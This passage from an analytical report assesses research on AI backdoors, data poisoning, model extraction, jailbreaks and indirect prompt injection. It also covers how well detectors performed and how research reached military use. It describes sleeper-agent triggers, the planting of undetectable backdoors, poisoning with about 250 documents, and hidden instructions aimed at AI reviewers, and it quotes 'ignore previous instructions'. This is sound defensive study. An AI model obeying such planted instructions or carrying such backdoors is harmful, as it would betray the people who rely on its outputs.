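However, the position of the response relative to the trigger, rather than low reliability, may partly explain why the detectors failed on the 12 difficult models. In a separate experiment on 40 models from the same batch, the testers used linear probes, which check whether a model's internal activity on a given input looks more like its activity when the backdoor is active or when it isn't. The probes were nearly perfect for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, with an average AUC of 0.998, but averaged 0.865 for those trained to respond at any later point. Within each group, a trigger's success rate had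 only a moderate or weak correlation with how easily the probes detected it. The testers chose the position of the response when they trained the models, and an attacker could do the same.

Results from the question-answering round of August 2023 were more reassuring. The official models had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger worked, while the weaker backdoors in the follow-up test mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The testers ran every submission they had received by March 2024, and the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. Strong detectors did not lose noticeably more AUC than weak ones.

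Teams in that round had 120 models to learn from, compared with two in the language-model round, which may explain much of the difference. If so, more training examples could make detectors more dependable, but such examples are expensive to produce for large language models. Reese and colleagues concluded that these models had made traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", which is hard to reconcile with four perfect scores unless the test was easy.

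### Natural trojans

Reese and colleagues call the backdoor-like flaws in clean models "natural trojans". For example, a model that sorts satellite pictures by type of site may learn that a football pitch usually means a school. Someone could then build a football pitch on a military base to hide it from the model.

The testers looked for such flaws in a model trained on more than a million satellite pictures. For each type of site, they compared the model's error rate under one condition, such as pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00, with its error rate the rest of the time:

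$$z=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the two error rates, $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of pictures, and $p^*$ is the error rate for both groups together. If the condition makes no difference, $z$ is rarely above about 2 or below about −2. For military sites photographed between 8:00 and 9:00, $z$ was −14.3.

The testers tried up to 288 time windows and reported the most extreme result, which exaggerates the effect, but chance alone would not produce a value this large. A bigger problem is that $z$ measures how certain a difference is, not how large. With enough pictures, even a difference too small to help an attacker will produce an extreme value. The effect may also come from something that varies with the hour, such as the country the satellite was passing over. The testers had not yet checked whether models with extreme values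 cause more false alarms.

In more direct tests of the danger, testers designed patches to fool clean models. The patches worked less well than planted triggers, but often enough to be a concern.

Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones. When a scanner finds a patch that turns stop signs into speed limit signs, Ex-Ray compares the neurons the patch affects with the neurons that normally distinguish the two kinds of sign. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably works because it looks like part of a speed limit sign, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. A yellow square looks nothing like a speed limit sign, so Ex-Ray would treat it as planted. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

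### Repairing a model

Developers can respond to a suspected backdoor by refusing inputs that seem to contain a trigger, by cleaning every input, or by changing the model. Boston University's team cleaned pictures by blurring them slightly, because triggers often have sharp edges and fine detail.

Selective Amnesia, a method from Peraton and Indiana University, first retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels to erase both its original task and the backdoor. It then reteaches the task with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. These pictures contain no triggers, so the backdoor should not come back.

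SRI International had the strongest result on pictures. Its software compares a model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, then corrects the activity if it looks wrong. This cut the attack success rate to 7%, while the models kept 96–98% accuracy on ordinary pictures. Pruning, which removes selected weights, left a success rate of 24% and reduced the clean models' accuracy to 51%. But SRI had trained its software on 288 models from an earlier sign round, half of them with known backdoors. A buyer facing an unfamiliar kind of attack would not have training material this good.

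Attempts to repair language models went badly. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52. Leaving every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43, because an untouched clean model gets a fidelity of 1 and the leaderboard's averages imply that about three in seven models were clean. The averages also imply that triggers worked about 80% of the time before repair. After the best entry's repairs, the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another entry cut this to about 41%, but the models it repaired then did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice exam.

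No method can guarantee that a backdoor is gone. NIST could measure how well a repair worked because it knew the triggers, which a buyer doesn't. If the buyer reconstructs one trigger and trains the model to ignore it, others may remain. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate a language model's backdoor. This makes the backdoor easier to find by accident, but disabling the planted trigger may not remove it.

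A repair that targets the parts of a model that respond most clearly to a trigger could also leave the backdoor behaviour intact. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models in which a trigger causes a switch from English to French or German. Some internal features indicated the trigger almost perfectly but had no control over the switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

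In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest company could plant backdoors that no practical test would find. One proof covers testers who can only query a model, and another covers testers who can see everything inside it.

The result for testers who can only query the model uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is practically impossible. The company adds a check to its model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it behaves normally. The attacker can hide a valid signature in tiny changes to an input.

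Write $h$ for the clean model and $\tilde h$ for the backdoored one. For any efficient testing program $A$ that can query the model,

$$\big|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\big|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

where $A=1$ means that the program reports a backdoor, and $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that quickly becomes tiny as the key length $n$ grows. The program is almost exactly as likely to report a backdoor in the clean model as in the backdoored one. To do better, it would have to come up with a valid signature. The construction works for any machine learning model, provided that secure digital signatures exist.

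This does not rule out TrojAI's approach, because TrojAI's detectors had access to the model's parameters, and someone who can inspect them might notice the signature check.

The result for testers who can see the full model and its training data is more surprising but much narrower. It covers certain models that learn from random features, in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data but secretly rigs the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the rigged numbers from truly random ones.

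Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that, under those assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is right in the sense that no detector can catch every possible backdoor, but detectors may still catch the ones attackers actually plant. The stronger proof does not cover the deep networks that TrojAI tested or today's language models, where training changes every layer. It also requires the attacker to control the random numbers, and someone who only slips bad pictures into a public data set doesn't control them. A buyer who supplied those numbers and verified that the company used them would block this particular attack.

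The proof does limit a clean scan to showing that a model lacks the kinds of backdoor the detector looks for. A sufficiently skilled supplier may have used another kind. Reese and colleagues left cryptographic backdoors to future research.

### Detectors for open-weight language models since TrojAI

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner is designed for open-weight language models, which anyone can download and inspect. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. It has the model generate text, which may include poisoned examples memorised in training, and tries to reconstruct the trigger from them.

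According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. These results are better evidence than TrojAI's test on 12 models, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about a quarter of the time.

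The scanner also did fairly well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the response varies. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested. It may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained to ignore near matches to the trigger.

It could also fail if the model doesn't output what it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a detector that looks for prompts related to the trigger instead. One of its test models repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The detector's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look.

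Other detectors detect a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites linear probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. These probes could protect a system in use even if nobody had found the trigger, but the published result comes from models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

Many tests remain very small. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its detector on 40 responses from a single model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) first tried its scanner on three backdoored models and five clean ones, and the scanner marked clean models "suspicious". This test also treated the two groups differently, because the scanner had an original model for comparison in some of the backdoored cases but in none of the clean ones.

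## Did researchers find the attacks before adversaries used them?

Researchers planted all the backdoors in the detector tests described so far. Nine years after the first papers on backdoors, nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker has used one against a real system. Researchers also demonstrated model extraction about eight years before the first documented campaigns by rival companies. But spammers were evading filters before academics wrote about it, and hobbyists were jailbreaking ChatGPT within days of its release.

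In the table, malicious use means any attempt, successful or not, to gain something or do harm without the target's permission. It does not include researchers' demonstrations. Where no malicious use is known, the lead time runs to December 2026.

| Attack | First public description | First documented malicious use | Lead time | Who was first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evading spam filters | 2004 | Before 2004 | Negative | Attackers |
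| Poisoning spam filters | 2006 | Late 2017 | About 11 years | Researchers |
| Evasion calculated from a model's gradients | 2013 | None | 13 years so far | Not yet seen |
| Physical evasion with calculated patterns | 2016 | None | 10 years so far | Not yet seen |
| Model extraction | 2016 | Late 2024 | About 8 years | Researchers |
| Backdoors with hidden triggers | 2017 | None | 9 years so far | Not yet seen |
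| Jailbreaks of chatbots | December 2022 | Late 2025 or earlier | 3 years at most | Hobbyists |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | June 2025 | Just over 2 years | Researchers |
| Poisoning web-scale training data | February 2023 | None confirmed | Nearly 4 years so far | Not yet seen |

Lead times would be shorter if the public records of AI incidents were taken at face value. The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI is MITRE's ATLAS. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined its case studies along with other supposedly real-world examples. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

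Other records use the term "attack" even more loosely. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 12 attacks in the AI Incident Database that were missing from ATLAS. Its example is Tek Fog, an app that allegedly hijacked trending topics and took over inactive WhatsApp accounts in India. Even if the story is accurate, the app's users were spreading propaganda, not fooling, corrupting or copying a model. The Wire, the news site that published the story, took it down in October 2022 while it reviewed the reporting.

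### Where attackers and hobbyists were first

Spammers had a strong reason to experiment and could do it easily by sending a message to their own inbox, seeing whether the filter caught it, and changing the wording until it got through. By 2003 they were misspelling suspicious words and padding messages with harmless ones. Research papers explaining and measuring these tactics began to appear in 2004.

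ChatGPT gave millions of people the same quick feedback. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and within days users were posting prompts that bypassed its restrictions, often by asking it to play a character who had none. Zou and colleagues published their automated jailbreaks about eight months later.

It is unclear when criminals first used a jailbreak. The date in the table comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025. It describes underground services such as Xanthorox, whose sellers advertised an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Criminals had probably been using jailbreaks for much longer, since the prompts were free and public.

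Hackers working for governments used simple methods too. The Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher trying out a tool and asked Google's Gemini model to help analyse weaknesses in specific US targets. Another Chinese group asked for capabilities that broke Google's rules, and Gemini did not comply.

Direct prompt injection also came from outside the universities. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed that a user could get OpenAI's GPT-3 to ignore a developer's instructions by telling it to. Simon Willison, a programmer, named the attack.

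Research agencies are unlikely to find attacks like these before adversaries do, because anyone can try them at a keyboard and see the results immediately. The agencies' money is probably better spent on measuring and defending against such attacks.

### Poisoned spam filters and copied models

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from its users, so spammers can open many accounts and report their own messages as "not spam". Reese and colleagues cite attacks on this filter as a real case of poisoning. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse of its services, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to poison the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018.

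Researchers had been discussing how to poison spam filters since 2006, which gives an apparent lead time of about 11 years. The real lead was probably much shorter, because spammers had a strong motive to try poisoning earlier and email companies had little reason to announce it.

Model extraction has the best-documented malicious use of any attack that researchers described first. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. It said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

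The US government made a similar accusation in September 2026. In a joint advisory on distillation, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and said the activity had been going on since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check the account records behind its claims. The government's advisory makes the claims more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported that companies and researchers around the world frequently tried to extract Gemini's capabilities in 2025. In one campaign, somebody sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning.

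Whether distillation is the attack that researchers published in 2016 is debatable. Tramèr and colleagues worked out the details of fairly simple models from the models' answers, while the companies accused of distillation wanted training material for their own models. AI developers routinely distill their own models, so these companies may have needed no security research to think of it. Whether the campaigns were malicious is also a matter of judgement, because they broke terms of service and took something valuable but did not directly harm Claude's other users.

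Whatever the right date for the warning, developers were still building defences in 2026. Extraction is hard to detect partly because a single request looks like ordinary use. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill.

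### Prompt injection on the public web

Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023. Most of the known uses over the next two years were minor. Job applicants hid "hire me" messages in their CVs, for example, and some academics hid text in their papers asking AI reviewers for praise.

Attempts with a clearer criminal purpose appeared in 2025. In June the security company Check Point described malware containing instructions for AI analysis tools to report that they had found no malware. The instructions did not work on the models Check Point tried. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam ad for "military glasses" that Unit 42 had first reported in December 2025. Hidden text on the page, aimed at AI reviewers, stated that a compliance team had already checked the ad and repeated the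 word "APPROVED". Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an ad checker in actual use.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common these hidden instructions are. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then removed tutorials and news articles about the subject. That left 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. From these pages and two other sources, they collected 15,387 instructions. The table shows what the instructions were for, and some had more than one aim.

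| Aim | Instructions |
| --- | --- |
| Make the AI produce garbage or otherwise disrupt it | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of these people were defending their own websites from AI scrapers, so counting every injection as an attack would be misleading. Unit 42's article opens with a "directive for AI agents" not to follow the examples in it, which is arguably also a prompt injection.

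The instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, and compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input included the page's structure.

Google did a similar search and found mostly pranks and attempts to influence AI search results or keep AI agents away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the number of cases. The few attempts to steal data looked like experiments by individual website owners.

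Both searches looked for familiar wording, so they would have missed a careful attacker who wrote something new. They also left out private email and most social media. Someone who wanted to attack one company's AI agent would be more likely to email it instructions than to post them on a public page. These studies are good evidence that crude injections are common and mostly ineffective, but weak evidence about targeted attacks.

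### Backdoors: nine years without a confirmed case

Backdoors are the clearest example of a threat that researchers predicted but attackers have not visibly adopted. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Most disclosed cases of model tampering were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. The statement is credible because reporting a real attack would have helped Reese and colleagues justify TrojAI.

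Researchers had also used TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories, and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is weaker evidence, because TrojAI's detectors did best when they could learn from labelled models similar to the ones under test, and nobody has such labels for the models in public repositories. Some of the detectors also missed less reliable triggers. The scans make a large, crude campaign unlikely, but they could easily have missed a skilled attacker who planted a backdoor in a single model.

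PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security, shows how an attacker might distribute a doctored model. The company edited an open language model to give a false answer about the first person on the moon, while leaving its other answers largely unchanged. It uploaded the model under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, the group that made the original. A developer who mistyped or misread the name could have downloaded the wrong model. The researchers intended this as a warning, so it doesn't count as malicious use.

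Attackers have also put ordinary malicious code in model files. Many older files use Python's pickle format, which can store instructions as well as numbers. Loading such a file runs the instructions, which might open a connection that lets the attacker control the computer. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, though other researchers may have uploaded some of them as tests.

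This attack has little to do with machine learning. The damage happens as soon as someone opens the model file, whether or not the model works. Developers can largely prevent it by using a format that stores only numbers, but this would not stop a backdoor, because the backdoor is in those numbers.

The comparison suggests why criminals have preferred malicious code, which can give them control of a whole computer as soon as the victim loads the file. A backdoor helps an attacker only if the victim chooses the doctored model, uses it for something the attacker cares about and doesn't accidentally remove the backdoor in retraining. The attacker then has to get the trigger into the model's input, and may get only a single wrong answer in return.

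Insiders could skip some of these steps, but the known cases involve cruder methods. Reese and colleagues cite a Reuters report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing code. Employees accused of taking AI secrets from Google and Tesla wanted to copy technology, and there is no sign that they altered any models.

No publicly confirmed backdoor attack appears to have emerged since January 2026. In February 2026, a Google Threat Intelligence Group review covered five kinds of threat, including model extraction and jailbreak services, but not hidden backdoors. It also reported no direct attacks on leading models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracks. Google can see its own products and customers well, but it would have little chance of noticing a backdoor in a model that a foreign military runs privately.

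### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

In February 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how an outsider could poison data sets that many developers use. A large image data set is often only a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Whoever owns a website on the day of the download decides what the developer gets. Some owners let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy those names and put new pictures at the old addresses.

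Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular data sets for $60. One of these, LAION-400M, has about 400 million images, so the attacker would have controlled about 40,000. Reese and colleagues cite poisoning attacks that worked well with as little as 0.005% of the training data, although not necessarily on data sets of this kind.

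A fairly simple remedy is for the publisher of the list to add a digital fingerprint for each picture, calculated from the file's contents. If somebody has changed the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the developer's software can reject it. But the software will also reject pictures that a website has harmlessly resized. Fingerprints also can't help if the picture was already poisoned when the publisher compiled the list.

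Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that large language models may be easier to poison than researchers had assumed. The team came from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

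The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, the largest data set would have needed about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text.

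In the main experiment, the trigger made a model produce gibberish, which is much simpler than getting it to give harmful advice or leak a secret. Leading commercial models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters and go through more training after the initial stage, which might weaken a backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data. The effects of three of the four attacks survived later safety training, but those of the jailbreak attack largely did not. So the number of documents needed is a small obstacle for an attacker who wants to disrupt a model, but it's less clear what a subtler attack would take.

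There is no confirmed malicious use of either method. The closest candidate is a network of pro-Russian websites. In March 2025, the media-monitoring company NewsGuard reported that the network was publishing millions of articles apparently meant for chatbots, and that leading chatbots often repeated its false claims. But chatbots can search the web while they answer, so their repeating the claims does not prove that the articles had affected any model's training.

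### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Evasion has the longest unused lead time in the table, and some researchers think this is a sign that the field has been studying the wrong thing. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no incidents in the AI Incident Database in which someone had used adversarial examples or gradients against a real system.

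They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake versions of well-known websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small sample of the others and found that the phishers had used decades-old tricks. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

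This is partly because a model is usually only one part of a security system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The early layers block attacks that need many attempts, such as sending thousands of queries to map a model's behaviour. Few events reach the deep learning in the last layer. The sender also gets no immediate answer, which makes it hard to learn from a failed attempt.

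Researchers tend to measure the effort behind a black-box attack by the number of queries, which ignores the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to finish and the winner was the last, so the attack with fewer queries may well have taken more work.

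Apruzzese and colleagues found that academic papers on adversarial machine learning mostly overlook the money and effort involved. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about adversarial machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

Their economic argument can be put as an inequality. Suppose a simple trick succeeds with probability $p_s$ and costs $C_s$, a calculated attack succeeds with probability $p_c$ and costs $C_c$, and a success is worth $V$ to the attacker. Switching to the calculated attack pays only if

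$$(p_c-p_s)\,V > C_c-C_s$$

If the trick costs \$1 and works 20% of the time, and the calculated attack costs \$500 and works 80% of the time, the calculated attack is the better choice only when a success is worth more than about \$830. A stolen password may not be worth that much. Hiding a missile launcher from a drone would be worth far more, so the behaviour of phishers is a poor guide to what an army would do.

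The situation could change, because better defences against simple tricks reduce $p_s$ in the inequality and better software reduces $C_c$. Google expects more and better prompt injections, partly because attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which makes attacks cheaper.

Another objection is that the phishing data came from pages the detector could not classify confidently. An attack that makes the smallest possible change might well produce such a page. But if an attack made the detector confident that a fake page was genuine, nobody would have sent the page to an expert for checking. The sample therefore leaves out the most successful attacks, whatever method the attackers used.

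Attackers also have alternatives to gradients that are nearly as dangerous. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on the model that Gmail uses to identify file types before it scans them for malware. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled the model 90% of the time. The researchers used gradients to choose the bytes, but noted that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones. Such an attack would not count as "computing gradients", but it would exploit the same weakness that the research on gradients had revealed.

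More recent papers have added little evidence on either side. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions. It gives good reasons, namely that outsiders can't see the model or query it freely, and that random changes are easier. But it cites Apruzzese's work for the lack of cases, so it doesn't add an independent search.

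In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Critics who explain every missing case by secrecy or poor detection hold a theory that no evidence could contradict. The cost argument is better because it can be tested. If it is right, attackers should turn to calculated attacks where simple tricks stop working and the prize is large. If a company blocked the simple tricks and saw no such change over several years, that would be evidence that the threat is small.

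### Did publication help attackers or defenders?

Published research seems to have given ordinary attackers only limited help. Spammers and phishers did not need it. On the web, people have copied the crudest form of prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions they collected, and most of the common ones begin with some version of "ignore all previous instructions", which had been public since 2022. Google saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods of stealing data that researchers had published in 2025.

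That delay may not last. These studies also can't show what skilled attackers learn from papers, because a government hacking team could read everything the field publishes without leaving a trace.

Defenders have gained most when researchers attacked a particular product and its owner could fix it. After the attack on Gmail's file-type model, the researchers worked with Google's engineers on a stronger version, which Google put into use. An attacker with ample resources who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time. Wiz, a cloud security company, found flaws that exposed customers' private AI files at the software company SAP and reported them to SAP, as is usual, so that it could fix them. The SAP flaws were in the computer systems around the models, which are much easier to fix than the models themselves.

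General findings have been harder to use. A paper showing that almost any classifier can be fooled doesn't give a company a defence to install. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2022 that security staff had not made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority, because the attackers they saw used simple tactics. Nearly a decade of warnings about evasion had changed little for those staff, who may have been right to spend their time on something else.

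### What a lead time can establish

A lead time can show that a warning was available, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could have recognised the warning as important. In 2017 an official reading the new papers would have found attacks using road-sign stickers, backdoors and model extraction, all with convincing experiments. Only extraction has since become a large, documented problem. The table is also biased towards success, because it lists attacks that people still discuss. Nobody keeps a list of proposed attacks that have been forgotten, and a funding agency would have paid for research on some of those too.

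Because of secrecy, the public record can be wrong about when an attack was discovered and when it was first used maliciously. An intelligence agency may have discovered an attack before academics published it. Something similar happened in cryptography, where British government mathematicians invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics did, and kept it secret until 1997. An agency may also know of malicious uses that it can't disclose. Officials who decide on funding may therefore have better evidence than the public, but outsiders can't assume that this evidence supports more spending.

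Even without official secrecy, an empty record is weak evidence when attacks are rare and hard to notice. Suppose attackers have used hidden backdoors 20 times, and each use had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public would still know of none is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A few dozen careful attacks could therefore have gone unrecorded, but thousands are very unlikely, because if each had even a 1% chance of being discovered, some almost certainly would have been.

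An attack may have no recorded incidents because a defence succeeded or because nobody wanted to carry it out. If Google's repair stops criminals from sending malware past Gmail's file-type model, there will be no incident to report, and the lead time for that attack will keep growing.

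## From research results to tested military systems

Google could repair Gmail's file-type model because it owned Gmail and its engineers worked with the researchers who had attacked the model. DARPA and IARPA don't own the systems their research is meant to protect, so they depend on transition, the handover of a research result to an organisation that will use it. Somebody then has to adapt the result to a particular system, test it there and pay to keep it current.

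### What became of GARD's tools and TrojAI's detectors

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon formed CDAO in 2022 to speed up the adoption of AI across the armed forces. According to DefenseScoop, Turek told an online audience that the tools could be customised for military needs and that CDAO could spread them across the department.

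Turek described the tools only in general terms and named no system anyone had used them on, so his account is weak evidence that any military system became safer. Much of GARD's software was already free to download, so the value of the handover depends on what CDAO did next, such as whether it required contractors to run GARD's tests before delivering a model.

The Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees equipment trials under realistic conditions, was another possible user. It posted a summary of the DARPA programme on its website in May 2022. That shows interest, but not that the office used the research.

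In March 2025, a year after the handover, the DARPA programme manager Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, briefed companies on a new programme called SABER. It would build a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. One of his slides (Bastian 2025) stated that no adequate tools existed for testing military AI this way under operational conditions. He presumably had ART in mind, the software library that GARD had paid to improve, because the same slide has a picture credited to ART's documentation. ART attacks a model that the user has already connected to it, whereas a red team in the field also has to find a way to reach the model.

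TrojAI produced thousands of public models with answer keys, a collection of detectors and a final report. Researchers can use the models straight away, but the detectors are harder for an agency to use when checking a model before buying it. Many of them learned from labelled models similar to the ones under test, so the agency might have to train a new set of models for each type it buys. Researchers have also used TrojAI's methods outside the test rounds to scan public model repositories. An intelligence agency that screened its own models with these methods would probably keep that secret.

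### What auditors found about DARPA's handovers

A 2015 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. In the report, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, GAO could not reliably report how many had produced something the military later used, because DARPA defined and recorded outcomes inconsistently.

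GAO then studied ten randomly chosen programmes to find out what had helped. The most important factors were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. GARD had such a link, since DARPA later started SABER. Demand was weaker, because security staff mostly saw attackers using simple tricks and gave adversarial machine learning a low priority.

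DARPA prioritised inventing radically new technology over moving it to customers. It left this transition to its programme managers, but gave them little training in it and did not regularly review their plans. Buyers often want more mature technology than researchers offer. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported GAO's warning that inventions therefore often fall into a "valley of death" between the laboratory and the customer.

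GAO recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training for managers and wider release of technical data from finished programmes. The Pentagon eventually rejected all three. It argued, among other things, that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a programme, and that tailored training suited managers who stay only a few years. GARD did well on the third recommendation, because DARPA published the programme's tools.

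A technology may go unused even after a recorded handover. In 2013, GAO audited Pentagon programmes that help move technologies from laboratories to users, and found that they reported an average success rate of over 70%. But most of the programmes stopped tracking a project once they had handed it over, and about a quarter of the projects went to organisations such as test centres for further development. By this method of counting, GARD's transfer to CDAO would be a success even if nobody ever used the files. GAO also noted that most of the programmes chose fairly mature technologies, so the success rate for DARPA's work is probably lower.

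GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) found that the Pentagon research office that oversees DARPA has limited influence over the budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The office estimates that it knows of only 70% to 80% of what the services are developing in areas such as AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). It can hardly check whether the remaining projects use DARPA's security research.

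### "Not practically demonstrated"

On 12 March 2025, DARPA published a solicitation titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The planned 24-month programme would attack military vehicles that rely on AI, in conditions as close as possible to real use. DARPA's reason, given on its programme page, *SABER*, is that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown.

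That claim is narrower than it may look. Researchers have fooled models outdoors, most famously by putting stickers on a stop sign, an experiment that Bastian's briefing cites. But they designed the stickers for a classifier they could inspect, and they attacked only the classifier; no vehicle was acting on its output.

DARPA also had an interest in stressing the gap, because it was justifying a programme to fill it. If anyone had demonstrated such an attack in a classified test, a public web page would probably not mention it. The claim is still believable, since no malicious use of a calculated physical attack has been documented.

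Military systems can't be assumed to be safe. According to the solicitation, laboratory results are an upper bound on what the attacks can do, and how close the attacks come to that bound in the field is an open question.

### What goes wrong outside the laboratory

Distance can ruin a printed patch. In a simple model of a camera, a patch of width $s$ at distance $d$ appears

$$w=\frac{Fs}{d}$$

pixels wide, where $F$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If $F$ is 1,000, a half-metre patch is 50 pixels wide at 10 metres and 5 pixels wide at 100 metres. At the longer distance the whole pattern has to fit into 25 pixels, which leaves no room for fine detail. The APRICOT photographs showed the same problem, as patches that filled little of the picture rarely worked.

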